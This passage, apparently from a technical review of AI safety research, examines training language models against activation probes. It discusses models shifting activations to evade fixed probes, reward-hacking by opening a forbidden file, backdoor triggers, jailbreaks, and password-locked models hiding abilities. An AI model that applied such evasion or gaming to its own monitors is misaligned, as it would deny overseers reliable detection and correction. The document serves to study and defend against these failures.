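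| Distinctions that linear probes cannot express | ½ (TV − TV_V) | 0.20 |
| Poor choice of linear probe | ½ + ½ TV_V − 0.65 | 0.10 |

Refitting the linear probe could recover up to 0.10, and a nonlinear probe up to another 0.20.

Experiments on text monitors show how large the avoidable part can be. Xu gave nine language models exchanges in which an assistant told a customer a personal detail from a file, sometimes from another customer's data. When the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, TV was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the language models averaged 60.9%. In a further test, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. When leaked and correct values were drawn at random from the same pool, TV was 0, and the models stayed at chance with or without the instruction.

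Better instructions or probes will not always be enough. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study an attacker who modifies a function so that it behaves differently on a secret input, the trigger, which a defender has to recognize when it arrives. If the defender has unlimited computation, the chances of success depend essentially on how flexible the class of functions is. They also prove that no efficient defense works for general circuits of polynomial size, using an efficient version of indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker kind of program obfuscation described earlier. Running the function to its end would help this defender only if someone could tell that the output was wrong.

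### When hiding a concept forces errors

Research on fairness supplies a related theorem about mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, consider a classifier that turns data about a person into a representation and predicts a yes-or-no label from it. The people belong to two groups with different base rates, meaning that the share whose true label is "yes" differs. If the predictions are statistically independent of the group, then

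error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates.

Within a group, the predicted share of "yes" can differ from the true share by at most the group's error rate, because each mistake changes the number of predicted "yes" answers by one. If the predicted shares are equal in the two groups but the true shares are not, the two error rates must add up to at least the difference between the true shares.

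A representation may hide the group only partly. In that case, the two error rates add up to at least

TV between the groups' labels − TV between their representations.

For a monitored model, the groups are requests with and without the concept, and the label is the correct response. For example, a hypothetical assistant should use SQL for 80% of requests that mention a database and 10% of other requests, so the base rates differ by 0.7. If its activations completely hide whether a request mentions a database, its error rates on the two groups must sum to at least 0.7. It could reach this minimum by using SQL for 10% of each group, and only where it is needed. It would then make no mistakes on other requests but fail on 70% of database requests. If the best detector on the activations had a balanced accuracy of 0.6, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' activations would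 be 0.2, and the minimum would fall to 0.5.

Researchers can apply the theorem to harmful behavior by using the comparison model's behavior as the label. An error is then any request on which one model complies and the other does not. With the earlier rates of 92% and 2%, if concealment were complete, the two error rates would sum to at least 0.9.

The theorem weights both groups equally, regardless of how common each is. If the concept is rare, a model could therefore make all the required errors on requests that involve it and barely change its overall error rate.

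In a 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon also construct a randomized classifier that reaches the minimum, so the bound cannot be tightened in general. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) proves a similar lower bound for hiding an attribute from worst-case adversaries.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on 1994 US census data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. They trained a network to predict income while a second network tried to infer sex from its last hidden layer, and they penalized the first network when the second succeeded:

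| Strength of penalty | Difference in predicted rates between men and women | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

Errors rose as the penalty grew, but the theorem did not require this increase. It sets a minimum error of 0.310 − 0.113 = 0.197 when predicted rates are equal, and the network without a penalty already exceeded that. Removing most of the difference in predictions raised the error by only 0.020. The strongest penalty raised it by another 0.065 and barely reduced the difference further, which suggests a problem with the training rather than an unavoidable increase.

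Concealment must therefore reduce performance only if the model's original errors sum to less than the theorem's minimum. A model easily meets this condition if it reliably shows a behavior on one kind of request and almost never shows it on the other. For less reliable models, the theorem may not guarantee any loss, so the amount of performance they lose has to be measured.

### Concepts that the output does not reveal

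Each of these guarantees depends on a difference in outputs. If the responses have the same distribution with and without the concept, TV(Q₁, Q₀) is 0 and the bound guarantees only a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The activations may still differ, but the model's behavior does not imply that they do.

The guarantee is nearly as weak for behavior that seldom appears. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares two versions of a model whose outputs differ only on rare trigger inputs. If triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs, the total variation distance between the two versions' outputs on a single query is at most ε. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed balanced accuracy for detecting the altered version would be at most 0.5005.

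Concepts about why a model gave an answer are the hardest case, and they include many that safety researchers care about. For example, a lie and a sincere mistake can consist of the same words. Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions with a hint and tested whether a linear probe could detect that the hint had caused the answer. This can't be determined from the transcript, so Denamganaï labeled each answer by running the model again without the hint. The probe could find the information in both models' activations. But a model can choose the same option with or without the hint's influence, so preserving its answers gives no assurance that the probe would keep working after further training.

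## Experiments that measure detection and behavior separately

Even when theory guarantees that some detector exists, only an experiment can show whether a particular probe still works after training. Three research groups have trained language models using probe scores and then tested the models' behavior and the probes separately. Together, their results cover all four combinations of monitor and behavior described earlier.

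### Fixed and updated harmfulness probes

The clearest case of activation obfuscation comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Libon and colleagues started with two models that answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and the version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without refusals. They fitted a probe to each model's activations at layer 19, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset, and then trained the model for 50 updates. In each update, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the probe gave every token of the answers a score z, with positive scores indicating harm. The probe loss was the average over all these tokens of

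max(0, 1 + z).

A token that scores 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the loss, one that scores −0.4 contributes 0.6, and one that scores −1 or less contributes nothing. Training minimized this loss together with the KL penalty on benign requests.

A model can lower the probe loss by writing harmless answers, but it can also do so by shifting its activations without changing its answers. As an invented example, suppose harmful tokens score 2 and harmless tokens score −2. Subtracting 3 from every score gives −1 and −5, which brings the loss to zero while the answers stay the same. The models did something close to this when the probe stayed fixed. The probe loss reached zero, but StrongREJECT scores stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe.

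These runs meet the definition of activation obfuscation, although the behavior weakened. When Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment, the behavior score settled between 0.53 and 0.62, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 before training. With a tolerance of 0.05, the target-behavior condition would fail. But about three quarters or more of the original score remained, and training moved the average harmful answer to the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

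In their other main condition, Libon and colleagues continued fitting the probe after every model update, running the same labeled answers through the updated model each time. A uniform shift no longer helps, because the probe's boundary moves with the activations. The linear probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, and this time harmful compliance fell sharply. The improvement did not depend on the mechanism behind ordinary refusals. Applying the procedure that removes refusals to the trained models changed StrongREJECT scores by between −0.03 and +0.07.

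Measured general capability stayed close to its original level in both conditions. After each update, the researchers asked 285 questions from MMLU and 100 each from GSM8K and IFEval. With 100 questions, Mistral's original GSM8K accuracy of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the test would show a large drop in mathematical ability but could miss a modest one.

Linear probes fitted from scratch to the selected models reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on held-out answers, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. On three other collections of harmful and harmless text, they reached at least 0.91. If the monitor is a refitted probe, these runs removed most of the behavior and left the monitor intact. The figures are generous because they come from whichever layer worked best, which puts them closer to level 4 of the five-level scheme described earlier, where the layer may change,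 than to level 2. However, most individual layers also remained readable.

#### Honesty

The honesty experiment used the same method on Qwen3-14B, with probes on 16 layers, and ran for 30 updates. The MASK score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe on each layer, to 0.70 with a group of nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes. (A group flags a token if any of its members does.) Each score comes from 100 prompts, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.07. The smallest gain, 0.16, is more than twice that.

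On a dataset in which the model is instructed to deceive, newly fitted probes separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training. But the researchers measured the improvement in honesty on MASK, where probes fitted to the instructed-deception dataset had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterward. Training therefore did little damage to the probes, but they were not good at detecting the kind of dishonesty that MASK elicits even before training.

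### Two ways to lower a probe's score

The fixed probe failed because training could change a response's score without changing the response. Fel and colleagues separate this effect from the one that developers want. Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes the response y, and s(y) the score its activations receive when it does. The average score is the sum of P(y) × s(y) over all responses. For a small change to the model, the average changes by

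Σ s(y) × (change in P(y)) + Σ P(y) × (change in s(y)).

The first sum covers changes in what the model writes, and the second covers changes in the activations for the same text.

In an invented example, a model writes a harmful response 90% of the time, with a score of 3, and a harmless one 10% of the time, with a score of −1. The average score is 2.6. If the model switches to writing the harmful response only 10% of the time, the average drops to −0.6. If it instead still writes the harmful response 90% of the time but lowers both scores by 4, the average drops to −1.4.

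Libon and colleagues let the training signal pass through the probe into the activations, so both sums contributed. The alternative is to use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The reward is a number attached to a finished response, and training uses it only to make some responses more likely and others less likely. The activations may still change, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations, but the training signal does not directly push the activations toward a lower score.

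### Cheating on a number puzzle

Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches on the number puzzle described earlier, in which a model must reach a target number and can cheat by opening a forbidden file. They trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle on the first try and slightly less if it took more tries. The target was always the lowest number in the prompt's range, so a model could earn the full reward honestly by noticing this pattern.

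To discourage cheating, the researchers lowered the reward for attempts whose activations resembled those that accompany forbidden actions. They took the probe's highest score on any token at layer 19 and compared it with the scores of other attempts at the same puzzle. An attempt one standard deviation above the average lost up to 0.4 points of reward. In one variant, the training signal also passed through the probe into the activations. In another, a separate frozen model read the text and supplied the score.

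Within ten updates of ordinary training, the model was opening the file in every attempt and no longer solved puzzles honestly. With any of the penalties, it had almost stopped opening the file after about as many updates, and by the end of training it solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

Any penalty might disturb training enough to prevent cheating, so the researchers also ran the experiment with a random direction in place of the probe's. With the random direction, the model learned to cheat just as it did under ordinary training. The suppression therefore depended on what the probe's direction represented. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating, instead of penalizing the probe's direction, worked in only one of three runs.

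The change in behavior also carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not trained on. A forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened it in 30% of games, and the model given ordinary training on number puzzles opened it in 99%. The models trained with a penalty based on the probe or a similar direction each opened it in at most 0.4%. The share of puzzles they solved honestly rose from 26% to between 48% and 71%, so they had not avoided cheating by giving up.

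In the variant described earlier, where the training signal passed through the probe, the original probe's balanced accuracy on stored attempts fell from 0.98 to 0.57. In the other variants it fell only to between 0.87 and 0.90, but this still raised the average error rate from 2% to between 10% and 13%. Refitted linear probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 in every variant.

The variant that reached 0.57 is not a case of activation obfuscation, because the record of opened files shows that the target behavior was gone. Someone who looked only at the probe would have seen it fail almost completely and might have concluded that the model had learned to cheat in secret.

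### The harmfulness experiment repeated

Fel and colleagues then used the same two models and training data as Libon and colleagues. They compared the continuously updated probe with a reward from a frozen copy of the original model. The reward depended on how far an answer's activations lay along the direction from the average safe answer to the average harmful one. A third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. It did not use activations, and a judge that reads text chose the pairs.

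The table gives results on requests that the researchers did not use to select models. The first number in each cell is for Mistral and the second for Llama.

| Training | StrongREJECT on harmful requests | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.72 | 91%, 89% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| DPO with a text judge | 0.38, 0.52 | 91%, 90% | 0.86, 0.87 |
| Continuously updated probe | 0.21, 0.30 | 91%, 86% | 0.64, 0.52 |
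| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.03 | 67%, 81% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The frozen-copy reward removed nearly all the harmful behavior and left the original monitor working almost as well as before. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests, with Mistral refusing a third. With the updated probe, harmfulness could fall below the values in the table, to between 0.05 and 0.07 on the main test set after 50 updates. By then the models answered only 36% to 52% of safe requests, so the researchers excluded those versions.

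Several controls point to the direct training signal as the main cause of the damage to the original probe. When the researchers used the same kind of probe as a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they let the signal pass through the activations, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the training probe was fixed or refitted. They also added a penalty that acted directly on the model's own activations to a training method that scored the text with the frozen copy. With this penalty, the AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 for Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 for Llama. These harmfulness results come from one run per setting, but the pattern appears in both models and again in the number puzzle, where the researchers averaged three runs.

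With a frozen reader, the model being trained cannot evade the probe by changing its own activations, because its reward depends on the reader's activations. It can still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe's AUROC was still about 0.85 and harmfulness stayed near 0.01, but the answers had degenerated into moralizing or repeated refusals. Mistral answered only 40% of safe requests, and Llama answered 58%.

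### Toxicity in a small model

An earlier study suggests that training a model can damage a probe even when the training doesn't use one. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained the language model Gemma-3-1B to respond less offensively to toxic online comments. They used a version without safety training because the standard one hardly ever gave toxic responses.

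For each comment, the model wrote five responses. A linear probe at layer 20 scored them for toxicity, and the least toxic became the preferred response for DPO and the most toxic became the rejected one. In a second condition, the researchers averaged the scores of ten probes, and in a third, a text classifier ranked the responses. After training, the researchers tested the probes used in training, two probes fitted to the original model but not used in training, and two probes refitted to the trained model.

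| Responses ranked by | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic responses 23% of the time. The two probe-based methods reduced toxicity without eliminating it, and every kind of probe could still detect it. These runs are closest to the cell for detected behavior. The probes were least accurate after training with the text classifier, even though that method did not use activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking responses by probe scores favors preserving the distinction the probe uses, whereas ranking them by text does not.

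The evidence for that explanation is thin. Each condition had one run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the drop from 23% to 14% has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the samples are independent. The damage from text-based training also did not appear in the later experiment on harmfulness, where DPO with a text judge left the original probe's AUROC at 0.86 and 0.87. The result is still a useful warning that, without a comparison run that uses no probe in training, researchers can't tell how much of a probe's decline came from training against it.

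Wehner and Fritz also tried a method in which the training signal did pass through the probe. They trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalizing activations that the probe classed as toxic. The method is meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without copying its tone. Toxic responses rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three responses in 100. The training probes had an AUROC of 0.942 with one probe and 0.958 with ten, compared with 0.974 for the same probes without the penalty. The probes therefore again detected the behavior, and the small drop in AUROC is in the direction that Fel and colleagues would predict. But the penalty also hardly changed what the model wrote, so this was a mild test.

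### One run, two verdicts

Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes need not reduce monitorability, while Fel and colleagues report that it badly degrades the monitor. Much of the disagreement comes from what they mean by "monitor", since Libon and colleagues base their conclusion on newly fitted probes and Fel and colleagues emphasize the probe from before training. When both groups tested refitted probes on harmfulness, their AUROCs were nearly the same, at 0.85 to 0.90 in one study and 0.84 to 0.86 in the other.

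The choice of monitor also determines where a run belongs in the two-by-two table:

| Training | Target behavior | Verdict with the original monitor | Verdict with a refitted monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmfulness probe (Libon and colleagues) | Mostly persists | Activation obfuscation | Detected behavior |
| Updated harmfulness probe (repeated by Fel and colleagues) | Mostly gone | Removal with the monitor lost | Removal with the monitor intact |
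| Number puzzle, signal through the probe (Fel and colleagues) | Gone | Removal with the monitor lost | Removal with the monitor intact |
| Reward from a frozen copy (Fel and colleagues) | Gone | Removal with the monitor intact | Removal with the monitor intact |
| Responses ranked by probes (Wehner and Fritz) | Reduced | Detected behavior | Detected behavior |

When the monitors are refitted, the table no longer shows any cases of activation obfuscation. Refitting helps an auditor who has labeled examples and time to fit a new probe, but not an operator who installs an update, leaves the old probe running and has no reason to suspect a problem.

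Some of the disagreement is empirical. Libon and colleagues describe the fixed probe's failure as a shift that left harmful and harmless activations separable, so a new threshold could mostly repair it. In the runs by Fel and colleagues, the original probe's AUROC also fell, so a new threshold would not have been enough. They also found that the frozen-copy reward suppresses harmful answers while preserving the original probe, so this kind of training does not necessarily make the probe fail.

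### The dispute over training on model internals

These experiments bear on whether developers should train on a model's internals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued against this in 2025, in a passage quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026): "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability techniques." On this argument, developers can train on a model's outputs and use interpretability tools to check how it arrived at them. If they also train on the tools' readings, they reward the model for anything that changes those readings, including concealment, and the tools become unreliable when developers most need them.

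In this argument, interpretability is a held-out detector, which is valuable because the model has not been trained against it. Similarly, a teacher who lets students practice on the exam questions learns less from their marks, even if the students have improved. In a 2022 passage that Byrnes also quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

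Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied in February 2026 that research on using internals in training is reasonable. Libon and colleagues cite the reply and agree that both the benefits and the risks need more experiments. Ordinary training has a similar weakness, which is one reason to do this research. It rewards outputs that look good to a person or a judge, so a model can learn to satisfy the judge without behaving as intended. Whether internals are more fragile than outputs as a training target is an empirical question. Interpretability also includes several tools, so when a linear probe fails at one layer, nonlinear probes or probes elsewhere may still work.

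A more specific worry concerns probes that developers refit repeatedly during training. A fixed probe puts pressure on one direction, but repeated refitting might push the model to make the concept harder for any linear probe to read. The evidence so far is mixed. In the small network described earlier, repeated linear erasure drove an input into a nonlinear encoding. In language models, the effect has been slight. Libon and colleagues fitted a new probe from scratch after every update and found that some later layers became harder to read, but the best layer still had an AUROC of at least 0.84. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral through a probe for 400 updates and found that refitted linear probes still worked and that nonlinear ones improved on them by only 0.02 to 0.04. These runs are short compared with commercial training, and the largest language model that either group trained in the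 experiments on harmfulness, honesty and cheating had 14 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues, of the interpretability company Goodfire, regard the question as open for frontier models.

Byrnes accepts the objection for language models but defends a different design. He argues that the human brain uses something like interpretability in its own training, because people feel rewarded or distressed by what they believe about a friend's welfare, even when the friend is far away. In his account, this works because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. A reward that depends on beliefs changes what a person wants, but beliefs are still shaped by how well they predict the world, so no part of the training signal pushes them to become unreadable. A language model has no such division, so the same signal can change both its behavior and what the probe measures.

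In a correction added on February 13, 2026, Byrnes concedes that a system can still learn to evade the detector despite this separation. If it already has one deceptive plan that sets off the detector and another that does not, rewards will favor the second whenever the system happens to try it. The experiments show both the benefit of the separation and this remaining problem. The frozen-copy reward resembles his design because training cannot alter the activations that the detector reads. It protected the original probe, but with longer training the models learned to write worthless text that scored well. In the coding experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, the model likewise turned first to hacks that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations.

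The behavior-preservation clause helps separate two harms that the phrase "training a model to evade its monitor" combines. Misbehavior can continue unseen, and developers can lose a detector they may need later. Obfuscation, defined with this clause, includes only the first harm. In the number puzzle with the signal passing through the probe, the second harm occurred without the first, so the same result can be read as a success or a warning. People who mainly want the model to stop cheating would point to the honest solutions, but the absence of obfuscation would not reassure those who want an independent check on future versions, since balanced accuracy was 0.57.

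Refitting a probe answers this question only where reliable labels exist. The researchers could fit new probes because they already had answers labeled harmful or harmless, or a log of which files the model had opened. To refit a lie detector after training, developers need new examples in which they know whether the model was lying from a source other than the detector that stopped working.

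## When concealment damages the ability being concealed

A model can keep doing what a monitor is meant to catch but do it badly. In the harmfulness runs with a fixed probe, the models kept answering harmful requests, but their StrongREJECT scores fell. One theoretical reason to expect such a loss is that a model that hides a concept from every detector may have to make errors on tasks that depend on that concept. A yes-or-no clause handles these cases poorly because the result depends on how good an answer must be to count as preserved behavior.

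### Answers that only look like compliance

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes many ways for a response to fall short of real compliance. The researchers used simple rules to pick out broken text, such as long runs of repeated words, and had a language model sort the other responses into categories. The main categories, apart from usable harmful answers, were these:

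| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | The response openly declines | Asked for malware, the model states that it cannot develop it |
| Soft refusal | The response moves to something harmless without declining | Asked for a message harassing a colleague, the model writes a supportive one |
| Pseudo-compliance | The response has the form of the harmful answer but nothing usable in it | A "program" has a placeholder comment where the harmful step should be |
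| Different topic | The text is fluent but unrelated to the request | Asked about counterfeit money, the model writes about the beauty of nature |
| Disrupted text | The text is broken, repetitive or almost empty | Asked for a plan to post fake reviews, the model counts upward from 1 |

Another category is responses that open with enthusiasm ("What a great question!") and then turn to something harmless. Pseudo-compliance is the hardest to recognize. It includes code that calls nonexistent functions and instructions with contradictory steps, so a reader may need some expertise to see that the answer is useless.

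The models trained against continuously updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, but they often produced disrupted text. Counting every response except explicit refusals as compliance would therefore give a compliance rate of at least 99%. But on a separate set of 40 harmful requests, training against a single linear probe lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.73 to 0.06 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.22 for Llama. Training against a group of nonlinear probes lowered the scores to 0.01 and 0.05, respectively.

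Refitted probes still worked in these runs, and in one harmless recipe a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". But the responses show that a behavior can keep its form and lose its substance, which could also happen in a run where the monitor fails.

Libon and colleagues point out that a probe's score does not specify what a good response looks like. Training moves the model away from activations like those of harmful text. A polite refusal, a recipe and a string of numbers can all satisfy that objective.

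The honesty experiment had a better outcome. When asked to argue that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original Qwen3-14B invented whistleblowers and suppressed records. After training, it objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming and described it. The researchers saw none of the broken text or changes of subject that were common in the harmfulness runs.

One possible reason is that the model already had a good alternative. In the three published examples, it answered truthfully when not pressured, so training only had to make that answer more likely under pressure. The versions of Mistral and Llama in the harmfulness runs had little or no tendency to refuse that training could strengthen. However, Qwen3-14B is also larger and reasons before answering, and its KL penalty used the model's own earlier answers, whereas the harmfulness runs used reference answers from a dataset.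 Because of these other differences, the comparison does not establish that dishonesty is easier to remove cleanly than harmfulness.

Longer training can make the text worse. In the extended runs by Fel and colleagues, answers to harmful requests grew until they filled the 256-token limit. When asked for a defamatory article, the version of Mistral trained with a frozen copy's reward produced a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer and a condemnation of illegal activity. The version trained directly through a probe produced little more than stray letters and commas after 1,000 updates.

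Harmfulness scores alone would not reveal this damage, since a model that writes nothing also scores zero. The training loss can also be misleading, because these runs excluded from the probe loss any token whose activation had grown to more than twice the original model's median size. Training through the probe eventually pushed tokens past that limit, so the probe loss could be low even though the activations had moved far outside their normal range.

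### Ability lost when safeguards are bypassed

In 2024, Bailey and colleagues found that concealment from an activation monitor made a model less accurate on SQL tasks, although the model still wrote SQL. The behavior persisted if it is defined as writing SQL, but weakened if it is defined as retrieving the right data.

Research on refusals and text filters has found similar losses. Souly and colleagues reported in 2024 that bypassing a model's safety training tends to reduce its abilities. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured drops in accuracy ranging from almost none to 92%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

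These percentages are relative to each model's normal accuracy. In percentage points, the average loss was 20.4 for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus, so the difference between the models is somewhat smaller on that scale but still large. It supersedes an earlier result from Nikolić and colleagues, who saw no benefit from size across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on a loss of ability when they argue that a system is safe. The same caution seems sensible for activation monitors, although the evidence is indirect. Evading a monitor that reads activations may reduce a model's abilities more or less than evading one that reads text.

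### Why the loss can go unnoticed

A loss of ability is harder to detect on easy tasks. Suppose concealment lowers a model's chance of getting each step of a task right from 99% to 95%. On a one-step task, the success rate falls by only 4 percentage points, which a 100-question test could easily miss. On a 20-step task where every step must be right, it falls from about 82% (0.99²⁰) to about 36% (0.95²⁰).

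Results from real models partly fit this picture. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each of five benchmarks depends on reasoning by comparing models' accuracy with and without it. Reasoning added 1 percentage point on a set of biology questions that mainly test recall and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions. The average relative loss of ability was 12.0% on the biology questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Five benchmarks are too few to isolate the effect of reasoning, since they also differ in subject, length and format. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend in mathematics, where some of the largest losses were on grade-school problems. Testing the concealed ability at several levels of difficulty is therefore safer than assuming that the hardest test will reveal the most damage.

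Automated judges can also miss the loss by scoring answers on whether they appear to comply. Souly and colleagues used Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones) to compare how automated judges and people ranked 17 ways of bypassing safeguards. A simple search for refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so methods that looked more successful by that measure tended to produce less useful answers. The two versions of the StrongREJECT judge reached 0.85 and 0.90.

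Even StrongREJECT is less accurate on responses that have some value. The version that prompts a general-purpose model differed from human scores by 0.077 on average across all responses, but by 0.196 on responses that people had given some credit. Many responses in the full set were plainly worthless and therefore easy to grade. A researcher who wants to know whether concealment has halved the quality of harmful answers needs accurate grades for the responses that are not worthless.

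One way around this problem is to use harmless tasks with known answers. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then checked whether the answers were correct once the models stopped refusing. With this method, no judge has to decide whether dangerous instructions would work. However, the loss of ability in mathematics may not match the loss on harmful tasks.

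General benchmarks leave out the concealed ability altogether unless someone adds it. The version of Llama that Libon and colleagues trained against updated nonlinear probes shows how much they can miss:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful answers) | 0.76 | 0.05 |

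The average ratio for the first three tests is just above 1, so by the usual measure the model lost no general capability, even though it had almost stopped giving usable harmful answers.

### Tracing the loss to its cause

A drop in quality after training against a monitor is not necessarily the price of concealment. Any further training can damage a model, and so can any penalty on its activations. Suppose a model writes SQL while researchers train it against a probe for SQL, and that they also train two control models. The numbers are invented:

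| Model | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Before training | 80% |
| Trained on the same data without a monitor | 70% |
| Trained with a penalty on a random direction | 60% |
| Trained with a penalty on the probe's direction | 40% |

The model lost 40 percentage points in total. Ordinary training accounts for 10 of them and the presence of a penalty for another 10. That leaves 20 points for the direction that encodes SQL, assuming the effects add up. Without the controls, the researchers would have attributed twice as much damage to the probe's direction.

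#### A control without the monitor

The first control needs the same data, number of updates and other settings as the monitored run. Nikolić and colleagues faced a similar problem, because teaching a model to refuse mathematics might have damaged its mathematical ability. They found that directly reversing the refusals restored nearly all of the original accuracy, so the refusal training did not cause the large losses.

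They also had to separate the effect of bypassing a refusal from that of strange wording. In one dataset, they rewrote ordinary arithmetic problems to mention things like bombs, which made a model refuse them. They wrote a second version about unicorns and other harmless but equally unusual things, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version. If the model got the bomb version wrong once its refusal was bypassed, the odd setting alone was unlikely to be the reason. A study of SQL monitors could likewise include unusual requests that do not require the model to hide anything.

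#### A random direction

The random-direction control shows whether any penalty of the same size would have done the damage. The comparison is fair only if the two penalties are equally strong. Activations may vary much less along a random direction than along the probe's, and then the same formula would produce a weaker penalty. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem in the number puzzle by penalizing each attempt relative to the others, whichever direction they used. Researchers should also try several random directions, since any one of them might overlap with something the task needs.

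This control can't separate concealment from suppression, where penalizing the SQL direction makes the model worse at SQL without hiding anything. To tell them apart, researchers have to record whether the monitor caught each query and whether the query was correct. If the queries it misses are correct at least as often as those it catches, concealment is less likely to be causing the errors.

#### A dose-response curve

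If pressure from the monitor causes the loss, more pressure should usually cause a greater loss. Researchers can repeat the training at several penalty strengths and plot detection and quality for each. Fel and colleagues did this in their harmfulness experiments. When they trained Mistral directly through the probe, strengths of up to 0.5 gave StrongREJECT scores between 0.16 and 0.30. Strengths of 1 or more gave lower scores, between 0.003 and 0.05, but every checkpoint failed their tests because it either refused too many safe requests or lost too much general capability.

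With the frozen copy's reward, some checkpoints passed at each strength from 0.25 to 4, scoring between 0.003 and 0.09. Low harmfulness therefore did not require the same damage, which suggests that the training method was part of the cause. However, the two strength scales use different units, and each setting had only one run.

Zhu and colleagues examined the relationship between evasion and ability in only one case, and found that ability did not decline further as a text classifier's suspicion scores fell. A defender in that case could not have relied on better evasion being accompanied by worse answers.

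### Hidden or lost

A model that performs badly may have lost an ability or may only have stopped showing it. Under the definition in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024), a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not. The ability is hidden from anyone who does not know a reasonable prompt that elicits it.

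Because nobody can try every prompt, the researchers tested whether further training could recover hidden abilities. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then trained these models on good answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

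If an ability returns this quickly, it was probably there all along. But renewed training can also teach a model an ability it did not have, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that outside such deliberately constructed cases, it is often unclear whether training restored the ability or taught it. A useful control is to give the same demonstrations to a similar model that never had the ability. If that model needs 1,000 examples and the changed model needs five, the ability was almost certainly hidden.

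Another check is to train on one subject and test on others. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in the rest, even when each subject had its own password. A few hundred correct answers about biology would not teach history to a model, so improved performance on history questions suggests the model already had the knowledge.

Failure to recover an ability after a brief attempt is weaker evidence, because the ability may only be harder to reach. When the researchers replaced demonstrations with reinforcement learning, the results on mathematics were worse because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. In a small test, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to recover as models locked afterward.

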